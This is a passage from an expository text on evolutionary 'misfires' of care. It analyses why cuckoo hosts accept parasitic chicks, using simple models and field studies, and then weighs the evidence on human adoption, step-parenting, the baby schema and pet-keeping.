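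(1 − *p*) + (*n* − 1)(1 − *p*)[(1 − *p*) + *ps*]

If a fifth of broods are parasitised (*p* = 0.2), the bird breeds four times (*n* = 4), and rejecting a cuckoo recovers three-tenths of a brood (*s* = 0.3), the accepter raises an average of 4 × 0.8 = 3.20 broods. The learner averages 0.8 + 3 × 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.06) = 2.86.

A different choice of numbers would not rescue the learner. Subtracting its total from the accepter's leaves (*n* − 1)*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*), which is positive whenever *s* is below 1, provided that the bird breeds more than once and that cuckoos take some broods but not all. To see why, compare the first brood with any one later brood, using the same figures:

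| First brood | Later brood | Probability | Learner's result compared with accepter's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own chicks | Own chicks | 0.64 | 0 |
| Own chicks | Cuckoo | 0.16 | +0.3 |
| Cuckoo | Own chicks | 0.16 | −1 |
| Cuckoo | Cuckoo | 0.04 | 0 |

Learning helps only when the bird raises its own chicks first and meets a cuckoo later, and hurts only when the cuckoo comes first. The two sequences are equally likely, whatever the value of *p*, but the bird gains part of a brood by learning in the first and loses a whole brood in the second. More parasitism makes both sequences more common but doesn't change this comparison.

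The value of *s* is low because rejection comes so late. By the time the hosts have a cuckoo chick to recognise, it has usually thrown out their eggs, so abandoning it can save them only several weeks of work.

The simplified version assumes that a bird learns only once. It also leaves out any harm that raising a cuckoo does to the parents' survival. If that harm were large, rejecting a cuckoo could be worth more than a whole brood, and the conclusion would reverse.

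### Why it is safer to learn eggs

The female cuckoo replaces only one of the host's eggs with her own, so a bird parasitised at its first breeding attempt still sees several of its own eggs beside the strange one. If it learns all of them as its own, it will accept cuckoo eggs in future, but it will also accept its own eggs, so it is no worse off than a bird that accepts every egg.

If rejecting a cuckoo egg saves a fraction *t* of the brood, learning adds (*n* − 1)*p*(1 − *p*)*t* to the accepter's total. With *t* = 0.6 and the other figures as before, the egg learner gets 3.20 + 0.29 = 3.49 broods. This calculation ignores hosts throwing out their own eggs, mistakes that can make rejecting a bad policy where cuckoos are rare.

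By the same reasoning, a parent that learned from a mixed brood of its own and parasitic chicks would later accept both kinds. Davies points out that parasitic chicks more often resemble the host's chicks when they share a nest with them, as in African *Vidua* finches, whose young have mouth patterns like those of their nestmates. We would expect this if hosts of these finches had learned to reject chicks with the wrong mouths. *When will rejection of parasite nestlings by hosts of nonevicting avian brood* concludes from a similar model that recognising chicks can benefit hosts with mixed broods, but acknowledges that hosts of such parasites generally don't reject them. Lotem's argument can explain why a reed warbler accepts a cuckoo chick, but not why so many cowbird hosts accept cowbird chicks.

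### Do hosts really have to learn?

Grim's main objection is that Lotem assumes hosts recognise their young only by learning. A bird born able to recognise its chicks would not be misled by its first brood. In the simplified version, a bird that always recognised its own chicks would get 4 × (0.8 + 0.06) = 3.44 broods, more than the accepter's 3.20. Grim also notes that in many species first-time breeders already reject foreign eggs, and that most studies have found no effect of a female's age on rejection. In species that reject nearly every foreign egg, young birds must be rejecting them too.

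The evidence varies between species. Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1992), in *Rejection of cuckoo eggs in relation to host age*, argued that learning could explain why some hosts reject only some cuckoo eggs. They found that younger oriental reed warblers in Japan were more likely to accept odd eggs. Moskát, Bán and Hauber (2014), in *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs*, found something similar in great reed warblers in Hungary, where cuckoos parasitise about 64% of nests. They put a foreign egg into each nest before the female had laid, and another when she had laid five eggs. Seven of the eight first-time breeders accepted the foreign egg both times. The 11 older birds rejected more, and four of them accepted the early egg but rejected the later one, while no bird did the reverse.

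This fits the idea that a female learns to recognize her own eggs by seeing them. But older birds have also seen more cuckoos, and eight first-time breeders is a small sample. There is also evidence against a simple form of learning in the same population. When researchers painted extra spots on each new egg as the female laid it, the birds did not come to accept the spotted eggs as their own.

Yan, Wang and Liang (2025), in *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, tested nests in China before any eggs had been laid. The warblers rejected all 12 plain white budgerigar eggs and 10 of 12 budgerigar eggs with painted spots, but accepted all 10 eggs from other oriental reed warblers. They had no eggs of their own in the nest for comparison, so they must already have had some template. The birds' ages were unknown, so the template could have been inborn or learned in an earlier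 year. The warblers also seem to have recognised their species' eggs rather than their own.

An inborn template and learning can coexist. *Egg‐Inspection Frequency Predicts Egg Recognition but Not Ejection in a Cuckoo Host* lists the American robin among species in which egg rejection is genetically determined. Yet Xu, Servedio and colleagues (2023) showed in *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* that experience changes how readily robins reject eggs. They put either a robin-like or a cowbird-like model egg into each nest, and a day later replaced it with a deep blue one. Robins given the robin-like egg first rejected 9 of 20 blue eggs, while those given the cowbird-like egg first rejected 18 of 23. Earlier studies of blue eggs alone had found rejection rates of 42% and 54%, close to the first group's 45%. The cowbird-like egg therefore probably made robins stricter,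 rather than the robin-like egg making them more tolerant.

All this evidence concerns eggs, whereas Lotem's argument is about chicks. The evidence weakens the argument as a general explanation because it shows that hosts are not limited to learning from scratch. But a species could have an inborn template for its eggs and none for its chicks. Grim says the few data on hosts' experience and chick rejection also count against misimprinting in most species. A proper test would follow marked birds from their first breeding attempt and control which chicks they raised. As of 2011, only one study had followed birds with known histories, and it observed natural broods without manipulating them.

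### The rarer enemy

If inborn recognition is possible, why have more hosts not evolved it for chicks? Grim's explanation is the "rarer enemy" effect. A host that rejects most cuckoo eggs seldom meets a cuckoo chick, so it would gain little from also being able to recognise chicks.

The figures from the simplified model show how strong this effect could be. Suppose that a bird with an inborn template sometimes rejects its own brood by mistake, at a rate *e*, and gets nothing from those attempts. Rejecting chicks pays only if the broods it recovers from cuckoos outweigh the ones it throws away:

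*ps* > (1 − *p*)*e*

With *p* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.3, *e* must be below 0.06/0.8, or 7.5%. If the same bird already rejects nine out of ten cuckoo eggs, only 2% of its broods contain a cuckoo chick, and the limit on *e* falls to 0.006/0.98, or about 0.6%. A recognition system that wrongly rejected one brood in 50 would be worth having in the first case but harmful in the second.

This predicts that hosts should evolve chick rejection mainly where they fail to reject the parasite's eggs, and Grim thinks most of the known cases fit. But it doesn't explain every host that accepts chicks. Dunnocks accept both the cuckoo's egg and its chick, so egg rejection can't explain why cuckoo chicks are rare in their nests. Reed warblers at Davies's English study sites accepted 81% of real cuckoo eggs, so egg rejection kept few cuckoo chicks out of their nests. Cuckoos may be too uncommon there for chick rejection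 to evolve. Across Britain, they parasitised about 6% of reed warbler nests, which would limit *e* to about 1.9% in the same calculation.

### Hosts that do reject chicks

Davies wrote in 1999 that hosts of the common cuckoo never reject the chick. Biologists have since found exceptions, even among reed warblers. Grim and colleagues reported in 2003 that reed warblers deserted about 15% of cuckoo chicks. The warblers may do this without recognising the chick as a cuckoo. A cuckoo needs care for longer than a warbler brood, so a parent that gives up after a certain time will abandon some cuckoos but few of its own young. This rule doesn't depend on a template of what the host's own chicks look like, so imprinting on a cuckoo chick by mistake would not disrupt it.

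Small Australasian birds called gerygones respond faster. Several species raise bronze-cuckoos, and researchers in two studies filmed parents carrying live cuckoo chicks out of the nest in their beaks and dropping them. Until then, biologists had seen hosts desert, underfeed or peck parasitic chicks, but never remove them alive. In one of the studies, the parents acted almost as soon as the cuckoo hatched, before it could destroy their brood. In the simplified model, this makes *s* close to 1, and Lotem's argument against learning becomes much weaker. The samples were small, and in the other study parents also ejected some of their own young. As Grim's explanation requires, gerygones accept the cuckoo's eggs, which are dark and hard to see inside a covered nest.

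How gerygones recognise the cuckoo is less clear. In New Caledonia, fan-tailed gerygones have both bright and dark chicks, sometimes in one brood, while the local cuckoo has only bright chicks. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* found that parents ejected cuckoo chicks but never their own, whatever the colours in the brood. Yet in measured colour, brightness and pattern, bright gerygone chicks were more like cuckoo chicks than dark gerygone chicks. Parents relying on sight alone should have made mistakes, so they may also use sound or smell.

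Superb fairy-wrens, another Australian host, desert some cuckoo chicks and start again. They have already lost their own brood by then, so they save only time and effort. *Host response to cuckoo song is predicted by the future risk* describes one cue they use, a "password" that fairy-wren embryos learn in the egg and later include in their begging calls. Parents feed chicks that give the password and may abandon those that do not. Unlike the cowbird's password, which leads a young parasite to its own species, this one helps a host detect a parasite. It also avoids Lotem's trap, because the chick learns the password from its parent, so the parent does not have to learn from whatever chick it finds.

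American coots show that parents can safely learn to recognize their young if they have a reliable time to do it. The parasites are other coots that lay in their neighbours' nests, so all the chicks are of one species. *How to learn to recognize conspecific brood parasitic offspring* explains that coots rely on hatching order. A host's own eggs usually hatch before a parasite's, so parents learn the features of the first chicks to hatch and turn against later ones that do not match. When Daizaburo Shizuka and Bruce Lyon arranged for foreign chicks to hatch first, parents discriminated against their own. Misimprinting on chicks is therefore a real danger, as Lotem supposed, and coots avoid it only because hatching order is normally a good cue. They also form a new template every year, so a mistake in one season need not affect later ones. In the paper's models, the differences in reproductive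 success between ways of learning were not enough to fully explain why coots relearn each year.

For common cuckoo hosts, hatching order would be the worst possible guide, because the cuckoo hatches first.

Grim argues that chick rejection may be more common than biologists have assumed. Many studies stopped before the chicks left the nest and would have missed late desertion. A host may also bring a parasite less food without abandoning it. People judge resemblance by what humans can see, but birds also see ultraviolet light and may respond to a call or a posture. Grim reported that every recent study that looked for discrimination against parasitic chicks had found some, but biologists may have looked mainly where they expected to find it.

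### Too little time, or too many mistakes?

Biologists have two general explanations for why hosts accept parasites. The *evolutionary lag* explanation is that hosts would do better to reject parasites but have not yet evolved a way to do so. The *evolutionary equilibrium* explanation is that rejecting parasites does hosts about as much harm as good, so acceptance can persist indefinitely.

The best worked case for equilibrium is the reed warbler's response to cuckoo eggs that resemble its own. Davies gives the figures. A warbler that always accepts raises four young from a normal nest and none from a parasitised one. A warbler that tries to reject a well-matched egg picks the wrong one 30% of the time. In a parasitised nest, the other 70% of attempts leave it with 2.5 eggs on average, since it also breaks some of its own, so it can expect 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 young. In a normal nest it makes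 the same mistakes and loses 1.2 eggs each time, which leaves an average of about 3.6. If *p* is the share of nests with a cuckoo egg, rejecting is better when

1.75*p* + 3.6(1 − *p*) > 4(1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above about 19%. This is a version of the acceptance rule, with the costs measured in the field. At Davies's main sites, cuckoos parasitised 22% of nests in 1985 and 9% in 1986, and the warblers accepted 97% of well-matched model eggs. When the researchers placed a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, rejection rose to 56%. The sight of a cuckoo makes it more likely that one of the eggs is foreign, so the birds were right to become stricter.

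The warblers also adjust their defences over the years. As cuckoos declined at Wicken Fen, the share of nests they parasitised fell from 22% in 1985 to between 2% and 6% in 1995–1997, and the warblers' rejection of poorly matched eggs fell from 75% to 25%. Davies calculates that this change in rejection was too fast to be genetic, so individual birds were probably responding to how many cuckoos were around.

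Strictness has drawbacks elsewhere too. Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Egg Retrieval as a Cognitive Indicator in Cuckoo Hosts*, placed eggs on the rim of Daurian redstart nests in China. The birds rejected 27 of 36 budgerigar eggs and 19 of 22 white models, but also 7 of 33 eggs from other redstarts, which Zhong and colleagues call over-recognition. The redstart eggs were foreign too, but they looked so much like the birds' own that a redstart would probably sometimes throw out its own egg if it had rolled onto the rim.

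The equilibrium explanation is less convincing for dunnocks. They lay plain blue eggs, and the cuckoo's egg is pale brown with dense spots, so a dunnock that could compare them should rarely make a mistake. Cuckoos also parasitise dunnocks about as often as they parasitise hosts that reject cuckoo eggs. Evolutionary lag is the more likely explanation, though rejecting eggs may harm dunnocks in ways that nobody has measured.

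The strongest evidence for evolutionary lag comes from North America. Hosoi and Rothstein compared grassland and scrub birds, which have lived with brown-headed cowbirds for a long time, with forest birds that met them only after people cleared the land. The old hosts reject more cowbird eggs, and among them the species that lose most to a cowbird reject the most. The new hosts show no such relationship. Selection seems to have had enough time to fit defences to the threat in the old hosts, but not yet in the new ones.

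Some hosts also lose little by accepting a cuckoo, or risk losing more by rejecting it. The Australian breeding season can last five months, so a pair of splendid fairy-wrens that raises a cuckoo first may still raise as many young that year as other pairs. This explains why cuckoos do little harm to fairy-wrens, but not why fairy-wrens raise them at all. In Spain, great spotted cuckoos destroy the broods of some magpies that reject their eggs. A magpie can raise some of its own chicks beside a cuckoo, so it may do better to accept the egg. This retaliation would not work on a reed warbler, which has no brood left to lose once a cuckoo has hatched.

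The equilibrium and lag explanations are hard to separate for cuckoo chicks. Lotem's argument and the rarer enemy effect are both equilibrium explanations, because both imply that a host that tried to reject cuckoo chicks would do worse than one that accepted them. To test them against lag, biologists would need to know how often a host that rejected cuckoo chicks would also reject its own, and they have data on this for few hosts.

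### When the cue has an opponent

Brood parasitism differs from the other misfires in this account because the parasite causes it and evolves in response to the cue the host uses. When a host becomes more selective, the cuckoos that still fool it leave more descendants, and the cue becomes less reliable. The goslings that followed Lorenz faced no such opponent, because people have not evolved to resemble geese. If goslings became more selective, fewer would follow people, and people would not evolve to fool them again.

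Common cuckoos in Europe have evolved at least 15 types of egg, most of which match the eggs of a favoured host to some degree. The match is good where hosts reject odd eggs, but cuckoos that specialise in dunnocks, which reject nothing, lay eggs that do not match at all. Birds that cuckoos cannot use, because they nest in small holes or feed their young on seeds, hardly ever reject a strange egg, since doing so would not have helped their ancestors.

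A parasitic chick can also adjust its begging calls within its own lifetime. Newly hatched Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos beg like superb fairy-wrens, their usual hosts. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes an experiment in which researchers moved some of them to the nests of buff-rumped thornbills. Over the following days, the chicks changed the pitch range and length of their calls until they sounded like young thornbills. Perhaps they kept whichever calls brought the most food.

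*Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* found that young cuckoos raised by brown babblers sound like their foster siblings, while those raised by blackcap babblers do not. Nobody has seen either babbler reject a cuckoo chick, so the similar calls may have evolved just to get more food, rather than in response to the host's defences.

Learning by hosts can speed up the contest, although one might expect it to reduce the pressure to evolve better inborn discrimination. Xu and colleagues modelled a cowbird host that breeds twice and throws out the most unusual egg in its nest if it differs enough from the next most unusual. A bird that has thrown out an egg becomes stricter at its second attempt. The more the simulated hosts learned, the stricter their inborn thresholds became, and the more closely the parasite's eggs came to match theirs.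 Presumably stricter hosts removed the most conspicuous parasitic eggs, which left better copies for the next generation of hosts to detect. The model included only one host species, so the cowbirds could not switch to another.

Real parasites can switch hosts. *Red-backed Shrikes (Lanius collurio) resist acoustic mimicry by the Common Cuckoo* describes the red-backed shrike as a host that the cuckoo has recently abandoned. Cuckoos once used the shrike widely in Europe but now parasitise fewer than 1% of its nests in most populations, probably because shrikes became better at rejecting cuckoo eggs.

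Cuckoo numbers also change with the hosts' defences. In a model by Fugo Takasu and colleagues, cuckoos multiply while most hosts accept their eggs. Rejection then spreads among the hosts, and cuckoos decline until the benefit of rejecting cuckoo eggs no longer outweighs the harm hosts do by mistakenly rejecting their own. The two species can settle at a point where some hosts reject and others accept, because cuckoos are rare enough that both kinds of host do equally well.

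## Why do people care for adopted children and pets, and is either a misfire?

A reed warbler feeding a cuckoo gives no sign of knowing that the chick is not its own. People who adopt a baby from another country, or bring home a puppy, know it perfectly well and care for it anyway. Nor is this rare. In the United States, where adoption and foster care recently involved nearly 247,000 children, 59% of newly adopted children were unrelated to their new parents, according to Segal, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Do parents favor their adoptive or biological children?*

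Care for an adopted child or a pet is a misfire if it comes from tendencies that selection favoured because they usually benefited relatives, and an unrelated child or animal triggers them. But such care might also benefit the carer, and if selection favoured it for that reason, it is not a misfire.

### Telling a misfire from care that pays

Each explanation predicts something different about who receives care and when:

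| Explanation | What we should find |
|---|---|
| Relatedness | Carers choose relatives, and do more for closer ones |
| Reciprocal benefit | Carers get back more than they spend, and do less for those who return less |
| Practice at parenting | Care comes before the carer's first birth and makes the carer a better parent |
| Reputation or courtship | Care increases when a mate or neighbours can see it, and falls when they cannot |
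| Misfire | Care follows cues such as infant features or early contact, even without any of these returns |

To show that caring for adopted children or pets is not a misfire, one would have to show that it brings a reproductive benefit. The deep reward many adoptive parents and dog owners find in caring does not settle the question, because that reward is part of what makes any parent care. Even a reproductive benefit today would not be conclusive, since it might be a lucky side effect.

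Knowing that a child is unrelated does not rule out a misfire. The Taiwanese couples in minor marriages knew they were not siblings, but this does not seem to have prevented sexual aversion between them.

### Adopting a relative or a stranger

In traditional societies, adopters are often childless or older couples who take in the children of relatives who cannot raise them. Segal and colleagues draw this pattern from the work of the anthropologist Joan Silk, who reviewed adoption in Oceania in 1980. Silk also found that families raising both adopted and genetic children gave more of their land to their genetic children.

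Hamilton's rule can explain both findings. Suppose that adopting a full sibling's child adds *B* to that child's expected reproductive success and takes *C* from that of the adopter's own children. The adopter's relatedness is 1/4 to the niece or nephew and 1/2 to a child of her own, so adoption pays when

*B*/4 > *C*/2

which means when *B* is more than twice *C*. A woman with young children of her own will seldom meet this condition unless her niece would otherwise fare very badly. For a woman who cannot have children, *C* is close to zero and almost any benefit to the niece is enough.

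Red squirrels fit the same rule. In 2010 Jamieson Gorrell and colleagues reported that five females had adopted orphaned pups during nearly two decades of fieldwork in Canada's Yukon. All five adopted relatives, and orphans with no living relatives nearby found no adopter. The females also adopted only when the benefit to the pup, weighted by relatedness, exceeded the harm to their own litter from adding it, so these adoptions are not misfires. Five cases are few, but the squirrels live alone on separate territories, so the females were not simply mothering whichever pup was in the group.

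Relatives do not always provide good care, though. *Adoption Does Not Increase the Risk of Mortality among Taiwanese Girls* cites a broad review of fostering in which many children fared badly with relatives, and an American study in which children fostered by relatives did about as well as those fostered by strangers.

Taiwan provides a more direct test, because families there adopted girls for other purposes as well as for minor marriages. A future daughter-in-law would bear the family's grandchildren, so kin selection predicts better care for her than for other adopted girls. *Adopted daughters and adopted daughters-in-law in Taiwan* (Mattison, Seabright and colleagues, 2018) found that both groups died less often than biological daughters. But the advantage was larger for the girls who were not adopted as future wives, the opposite of the prediction. Families may have picked healthy girls,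 so the lower death rates do not prove that adopted girls received better care.

When the adopted child is a stranger, relatedness is zero, so the left side of the inequality is zero however much the child benefits. Hamilton's rule therefore cannot favour adoption that reduces the adopter's own reproduction at all. But *C* may still be small, because many people who adopt cannot have children. Their main reproductive loss is the help they might have given to nieces and nephews instead.

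### What adopted children receive

In 2009 K. Gibson published a survey of parents who had at least one genetic and one adopted child over 22. Comparing children within one family removes differences in wealth and education between families. *Adoption and parental investment (2009)*, a blog post that quotes the study at length, reports that parents were more likely to have given their adopted children preschool, private tutoring, summer school, cars, rent, personal loans and time with sports, and that none of the significant differences favoured genetic children.

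Parents in Gibson's study seem to have spent more on their adopted children than on their biological children because the adopted children needed more help. The adopted children had completed fewer years of school and were more likely to have divorced, been arrested, received public assistance or needed treatment for mental health problems or addiction. Gibson did not conclude that parents loved their adopted children more.

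If parents weighted each child's need by relatedness, an unrelated child's need would count for nothing. The parents in the survey instead responded to need in much the same way whether or not the child was genetically theirs. The survey also offers little support for reciprocal benefit as an explanation, since the children who received the most help were those having the most trouble supporting themselves.

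Later evidence is less favourable to adopted children. *Adoption Status and Parental Investments* (Gibby, Wikle and Thomas, 2021) also compared siblings within families, using American surveys. Among 1,152 children in a time-use survey, parents spent less time each day with adopted children than with biological ones, including less time one-on-one. In a second survey of 34,673 children, 90% were in families that sent either all of their children to private school or none. Where siblings differed, adopted children were less likely than biological children to attend private school.

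The two studies may not conflict. Gibson asked about the help parents gave throughout a child's upbringing and into adult life, when a child's difficulties become expensive, while Gibby and colleagues looked at ordinary days and current schooling. Parents could spend slightly less time with an adopted child and still pay for a tutor when that child fell behind. Gibson's results may also depend on what parents chose to remember.

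Comparisons between adoptive and biological families can mislead, because adoptive parents tend to be richer and better educated and, unlike biological parents, are screened by adoption agencies. *Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents (2007)* found that families with two adoptive parents invested more in young children than any other type of family, but that after adjusting for income and education, their investment was similar to that of families with two biological parents.

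Segal and colleagues also controlled for age by studying 135 pairs of "virtual twins", unrelated children less than about nine months apart who had both joined the family by their first birthday. In 41 of the pairs, one child was adopted and the other was the parents' biological child. Parents rated both children equally on good traits but ascribed more bad traits to the adopted child. This could be a bias against unrelated children, or it could be accurate, since other studies have found more behavioural problems among adopted children.

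Embryo donation separates genetic relatedness from pregnancy, because the mother gives birth to a child who is genetically unrelated to either parent. Segal and colleagues describe a study of 21 such families that found no difference in parenting quality compared with families who had used their own eggs and sperm in IVF. With so few families, the study could have missed a modest difference, but it gives no sign that parents need a genetic tie to become attached.

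Grandparents are another useful case because they usually did not decide to adopt. *Grandparental Childcare for Biological, Adopted, and Step-Offspring* (Tanskanen, Danielsbacka and Rotkirch, 2020) used European surveys covering more than 57,000 pairs of grandparents and adult children. Grandparents were as likely to look after adopted grandchildren as biological ones, but less likely to look after step-grandchildren. Some of the adopted children may have been relatives, and adoptive families are uncommon enough that the surveys could have missed a small difference.

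None of these studies suggests that adoption is mainly practice for parenthood. Many adopters are older or infertile, and the parents Gibson studied also had genetic children. Reputation is harder to rule out as a motive. Adoptive parents may try especially hard because they expect others to doubt them, which sociologists call compensation. But if reputation were the main motive, we might expect adopted children to do best on things that neighbours can see, such as private school, and Gibby and colleagues found no such advantage.

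### Why are step-parents different?

On average, stepchildren receive less care than children adopted from outside the family, though neither are genetically related to the adult. In the best-known comparisons, cited by Segal and colleagues, the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson estimated that stepchildren were 40 times as likely to suffer physical abuse as children living with their genetic parents, and up to 100 times as likely to be killed by a step-parent.

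Such ratios can make ordinary step-parents seem more dangerous than they are. If genetic parents killed, for example, three in every million young children each year, a rate 100 times as high would be three in every 10,000. Daly and Perry (2022), in *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors' Progeny by Replacement Mates*, conclude that the average step-parent invests less than the average birth parent but more than nothing. They also reject the idea that people evolved to kill stepchildren, partly because such killings are extremely rare.

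Critics have questioned the size of the ratios. The philosopher David Buller argued that officials may be more likely to record an injury as abuse if there is a step-parent in the home. Hans Temrin and colleagues found no extra risk to stepchildren in Swedish homicide records. Daly and Wilson replied that this comparison ignored age, which matters because babies are the most likely victims and seldom have step-parents. Tanskanen and colleagues cite a national US household survey that did not rely on official records. It also found less abuse and neglect in homes with two biological or two adoptive parents than in homes with a step-parent. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that stepchildren face a higher risk, but the largest ratios may not apply in every country.

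Part of the explanation is that adopters were looking for a child, while step-parents were looking for a partner. Biologists use the term *mating effort* for care that helps to win or keep a partner. If a stepfather's care is mating effort, it should depend on his relationship with the child's mother.

*Parental Investment by Birth Fathers and Stepfathers* tested this in Germany by asking adolescents and adults about the fathers they grew up with. Birth fathers invested more while they were still with the mother, which fits mating effort. But birth fathers who had separated from her still invested more than stepfathers, so the relationship with the mother was not the only influence. In a Dutch study, however, children were emotionally closer on average to stepfathers than to separated birth fathers. Closeness and investment are different measures, and a child may grow close to a stepfather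 simply by living with him and a loving mother.

Theories in which people respond directly to genetic relatedness have trouble explaining the difference between adoption and step-parenthood. The difference is easier to explain if people respond to cues. An adopted child often arrives as a baby, in the care of adults who badly want one, while a stepchild may arrive at ten and already have two parents. But the adults differ too, and no one can assign children at random to adopters and step-parents.

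### When hormones or infants set off care

Some animals adopt for reasons that have nothing to do with kinship. Emperor penguins that have lost their own chick often seize another bird's. They usually abandon it before long, so neither bird benefits much. Frédéric Angelier and colleagues suspected that prolactin, a hormone that promotes parental care in birds, contributed to this behaviour. In 2006 they reported that penguins given a drug that lowers prolactin kidnapped fewer chicks than untreated birds.

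A penguin parent spends weeks at sea and must still be willing to return and feed its chick. Prolactin in this species therefore stays high even when the parent can't see or hear a chick. A parent whose chick dies still has a strong drive to care, and the colony is full of other birds' young. Kidnapping one of them appears to be a by-product of a hormone system that works well for parents whose chicks survive.

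*Two wild female bonobos adopted infants from a different social group* describes a longer commitment. One of the females, Marie, already had two dependent offspring, aged about two and five. She carried and nursed the adopted infant along with her younger one. She groomed all three, but her own offspring more often, and the older one was distressed when Marie stopped carrying her. Marie was an experienced mother, so she probably did not adopt to practise mothering, and the infant was probably not close kin because it came from another group. Adopters might benefit later, for example by gaining an ally, but two cases are too few to show whether they do.

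Tanskanen and colleagues object to calling adoption a misfire because the capacity to adopt is typical of our species and many other primates. They suggest that it evolved because most children available for adoption in small ancestral communities were at least distant relatives. This is a good reason to think the capacity is an adaptation, but some uses of it could still be misfires. The tendency to follow is also typical of goslings, and some of them followed Lorenz instead of a goose.

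If the suggested history is right, a nearby infant in need was once a fairly good cue of kinship, but adoption agencies have made it a poor one. Segal and colleagues therefore describe the adoption of strangers as a likely misfiring of an evolved desire for children. That is the best reading of the evidence, provided that "misfire" means a failure by the standard of selection and not by that of the parents, who wanted a child to raise and have one.

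### What does a baby look like?

A puppy is a less likely target of human care than a human infant, so it must resemble an infant closely enough to attract that care. In 1943 Lorenz proposed that people respond instinctively to a set of infantile features, the *baby schema*. He listed a relatively large head, a prominent, domed forehead, large eyes set below the middle of the skull, short thick limbs, a rounded body, a soft, elastic surface, and chubby cheeks. He later added clumsy movement. In his account, a child, doll or animal seems cuter the more of these features it has and the stronger they are.

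Only the human pair in Lorenz's famous drawing shows a child and an adult, though the whole drawing is often taken to compare young with adults. The other pairs contrast species or breeds: a jerboa with a hare, a Pekinese with a hound, and a robin with a golden oriole. Lorenz was therefore arguing from the start that people could direct parental feelings towards animals that were not young.

Experiments support part of his idea. When researchers altered photographs of babies to give them larger eyes and foreheads, wider faces, and smaller noses and mouths, adults rated the faces as cuter and said they felt more motivated to look after the babies. In another experiment, children looked longer at dogs and cats with similarly altered faces. Cars with infantile features can also seem cute.

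Kawaguchi and Waller (2024), in *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, argue that the concept is less well defined than its popularity suggests. Some researchers use the term for any infant's face, while others use it for a scale of features on which an adult can also score highly. A small nose and mouth are now part of the standard definition but are not in Lorenz's list. The features also don't work independently. Eye size alone, for instance, is only weakly related to how cute a face seems.

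The looser definitions make some explanations circular. If "baby schema" means whatever people find cute, it cannot explain why they find dogs cute. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure which features distinguish real infants from adults, then test whether those features increase care. Kawaguchi and Waller point out that the standard method instead starts from a fixed list of features, so it remains unclear whether real infants have them all.

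There is even less evidence that the baby schema works across species. Nearly all the research concerns people's reactions, and Kawaguchi and Waller knew of no study testing whether an infant's facial features affect how much care non-human parents give it. When people judged the faces of Barbary macaques, a higher baby-schema score did not make an animal seem younger or cuter, though it did make it seem healthier and more female. Strong sensitivity to these features may be unique to humans, in which case we cannot assume that we inherited it from a distant ancestor.

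### How much is pet care like child care?

A representative survey in Hungary found that 16% of owners saw their dog as a child. *My Little Son, My Everything* (Udvarhelyi-Tóth, Szalma and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure as background to interviews with 28 female dog owners, 13 of them mothers. In *The role of dogs is associated with owner management practices and characteristics*, 84.8% of owners said it was totally true that their dog was a family member and 68.4% that it was a friend, but they disagreed sharply about whether it was a child.

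Many of the women Udvarhelyi-Tóth and colleagues interviewed called themselves their dog's mother, kept bedtime rituals or baked birthday cakes. One called her dog a "zero child", meaning preparation for a real one. Others rejected the comparison, including a woman who trained her dogs for agility and saw them more as a hobby. The women who had children loved their dogs but put their children first. One said that if her son turned out to be allergic and no remedy worked, she would have to give the dog up. Another woman, who had no children, rated the responsibility of raising a child at ten and of keeping a dog at 0.01.

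These were mostly educated women from Budapest whom the researchers found through acquaintances, so their views may not be typical. A British study found something similar, though. Lumbis, Yam and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative study of diet choice and feeding management*, interviewed 17 people who fed both a young child and a cat or dog. The interviewees saw feeding both well as a moral duty, but generally put the children's needs first. All of them already had children, so the interviews show how they ranked child and pet but cannot show whether their treatment of the pet had changed. Some of the Hungarian mothers did describe a change, and one regretted having too little time for her dog since her child was born. In an American survey reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), parents and non-parents trained and played with their pets about equally, but non-parents were more likely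 to do the general care themselves.

*Health anxiety by proxy differs in phenomenology between parents and dog owners* (Lass-Hennemann, Braun and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people's bonds with dogs and with children are not interchangeable. If a single system for care treated dogs simply as children, worry about a dog should resemble worry about a child. The researchers gave matching questionnaires to 204 parents and 200 childless dog owners. On a scale from 26 to 130, dog owners averaged 57.5 for anxiety about their dog's health, and parents averaged 50.1 for anxiety about their child's. But more strongly attached dog owners worried more (a correlation of 0.40), while more strongly attached parents worried less (−0.45). Part of this contrast may come from the different scales the researchers had to use for attachment to dogs and children, and owners also cannot ask a dog what hurts.

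Pet-keeping of this kind is also far from universal. *Function predicts how people treat their dogs in a global sample* notes that an estimated 75% of the world's dogs do not live as Western pets do. *An Exploration of Attitudes toward Dogs among College Students in Bangalore, India* cites a cross-cultural study in which dogs were the most common pet but were often used for hunting, guarding, pest control or food. A cue that all people share cannot by itself explain why only some people treat dogs like babies.

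### Do pets take the place of children?

In 2022 Pope Francis complained that "dogs and cats take the place of children". If they do, pet care leaves people with fewer descendants and looks more like a warbler raising a cuckoo's chick. *Cats, Dogs, and Babies* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined this in Taiwan, where new pet registrations now outnumber births, by linking the pet registry to tax and family records for 23 million people.

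People with children were 0.9 percentage points more likely than people without to have a registered dog, and about 0.5 points less likely to have a registered cat, after adjustment for age, income, marriage and other differences. People who got a dog were then 33% more likely to have a baby than people who got a dog later. This increase occurred only in people who had no children yet. After a birth, people became less likely to get a dog.

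Chen and colleagues favour the idea that a dog is a "practice child", which lets a couple test how well they share the work of caring. But settling down may lead couples both to get a dog and to have a baby. Marriage rates in the same data began to diverge well before people got the dog, as we would expect if many couples marry, then get a dog, then have a baby. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of these events cannot prove cause.

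They test causation more directly using the bonuses that Taiwanese counties introduced at different times for having a baby. In the first year of a bonus, the annual chance of getting a dog rose by 0.07 percentage points from a base of 0.33%, an increase of about 21%. If dogs replaced children, making children cheaper should have reduced the demand for dogs. However, the effect faded within a few years, and the comparison doesn't show how owning a dog affects births.

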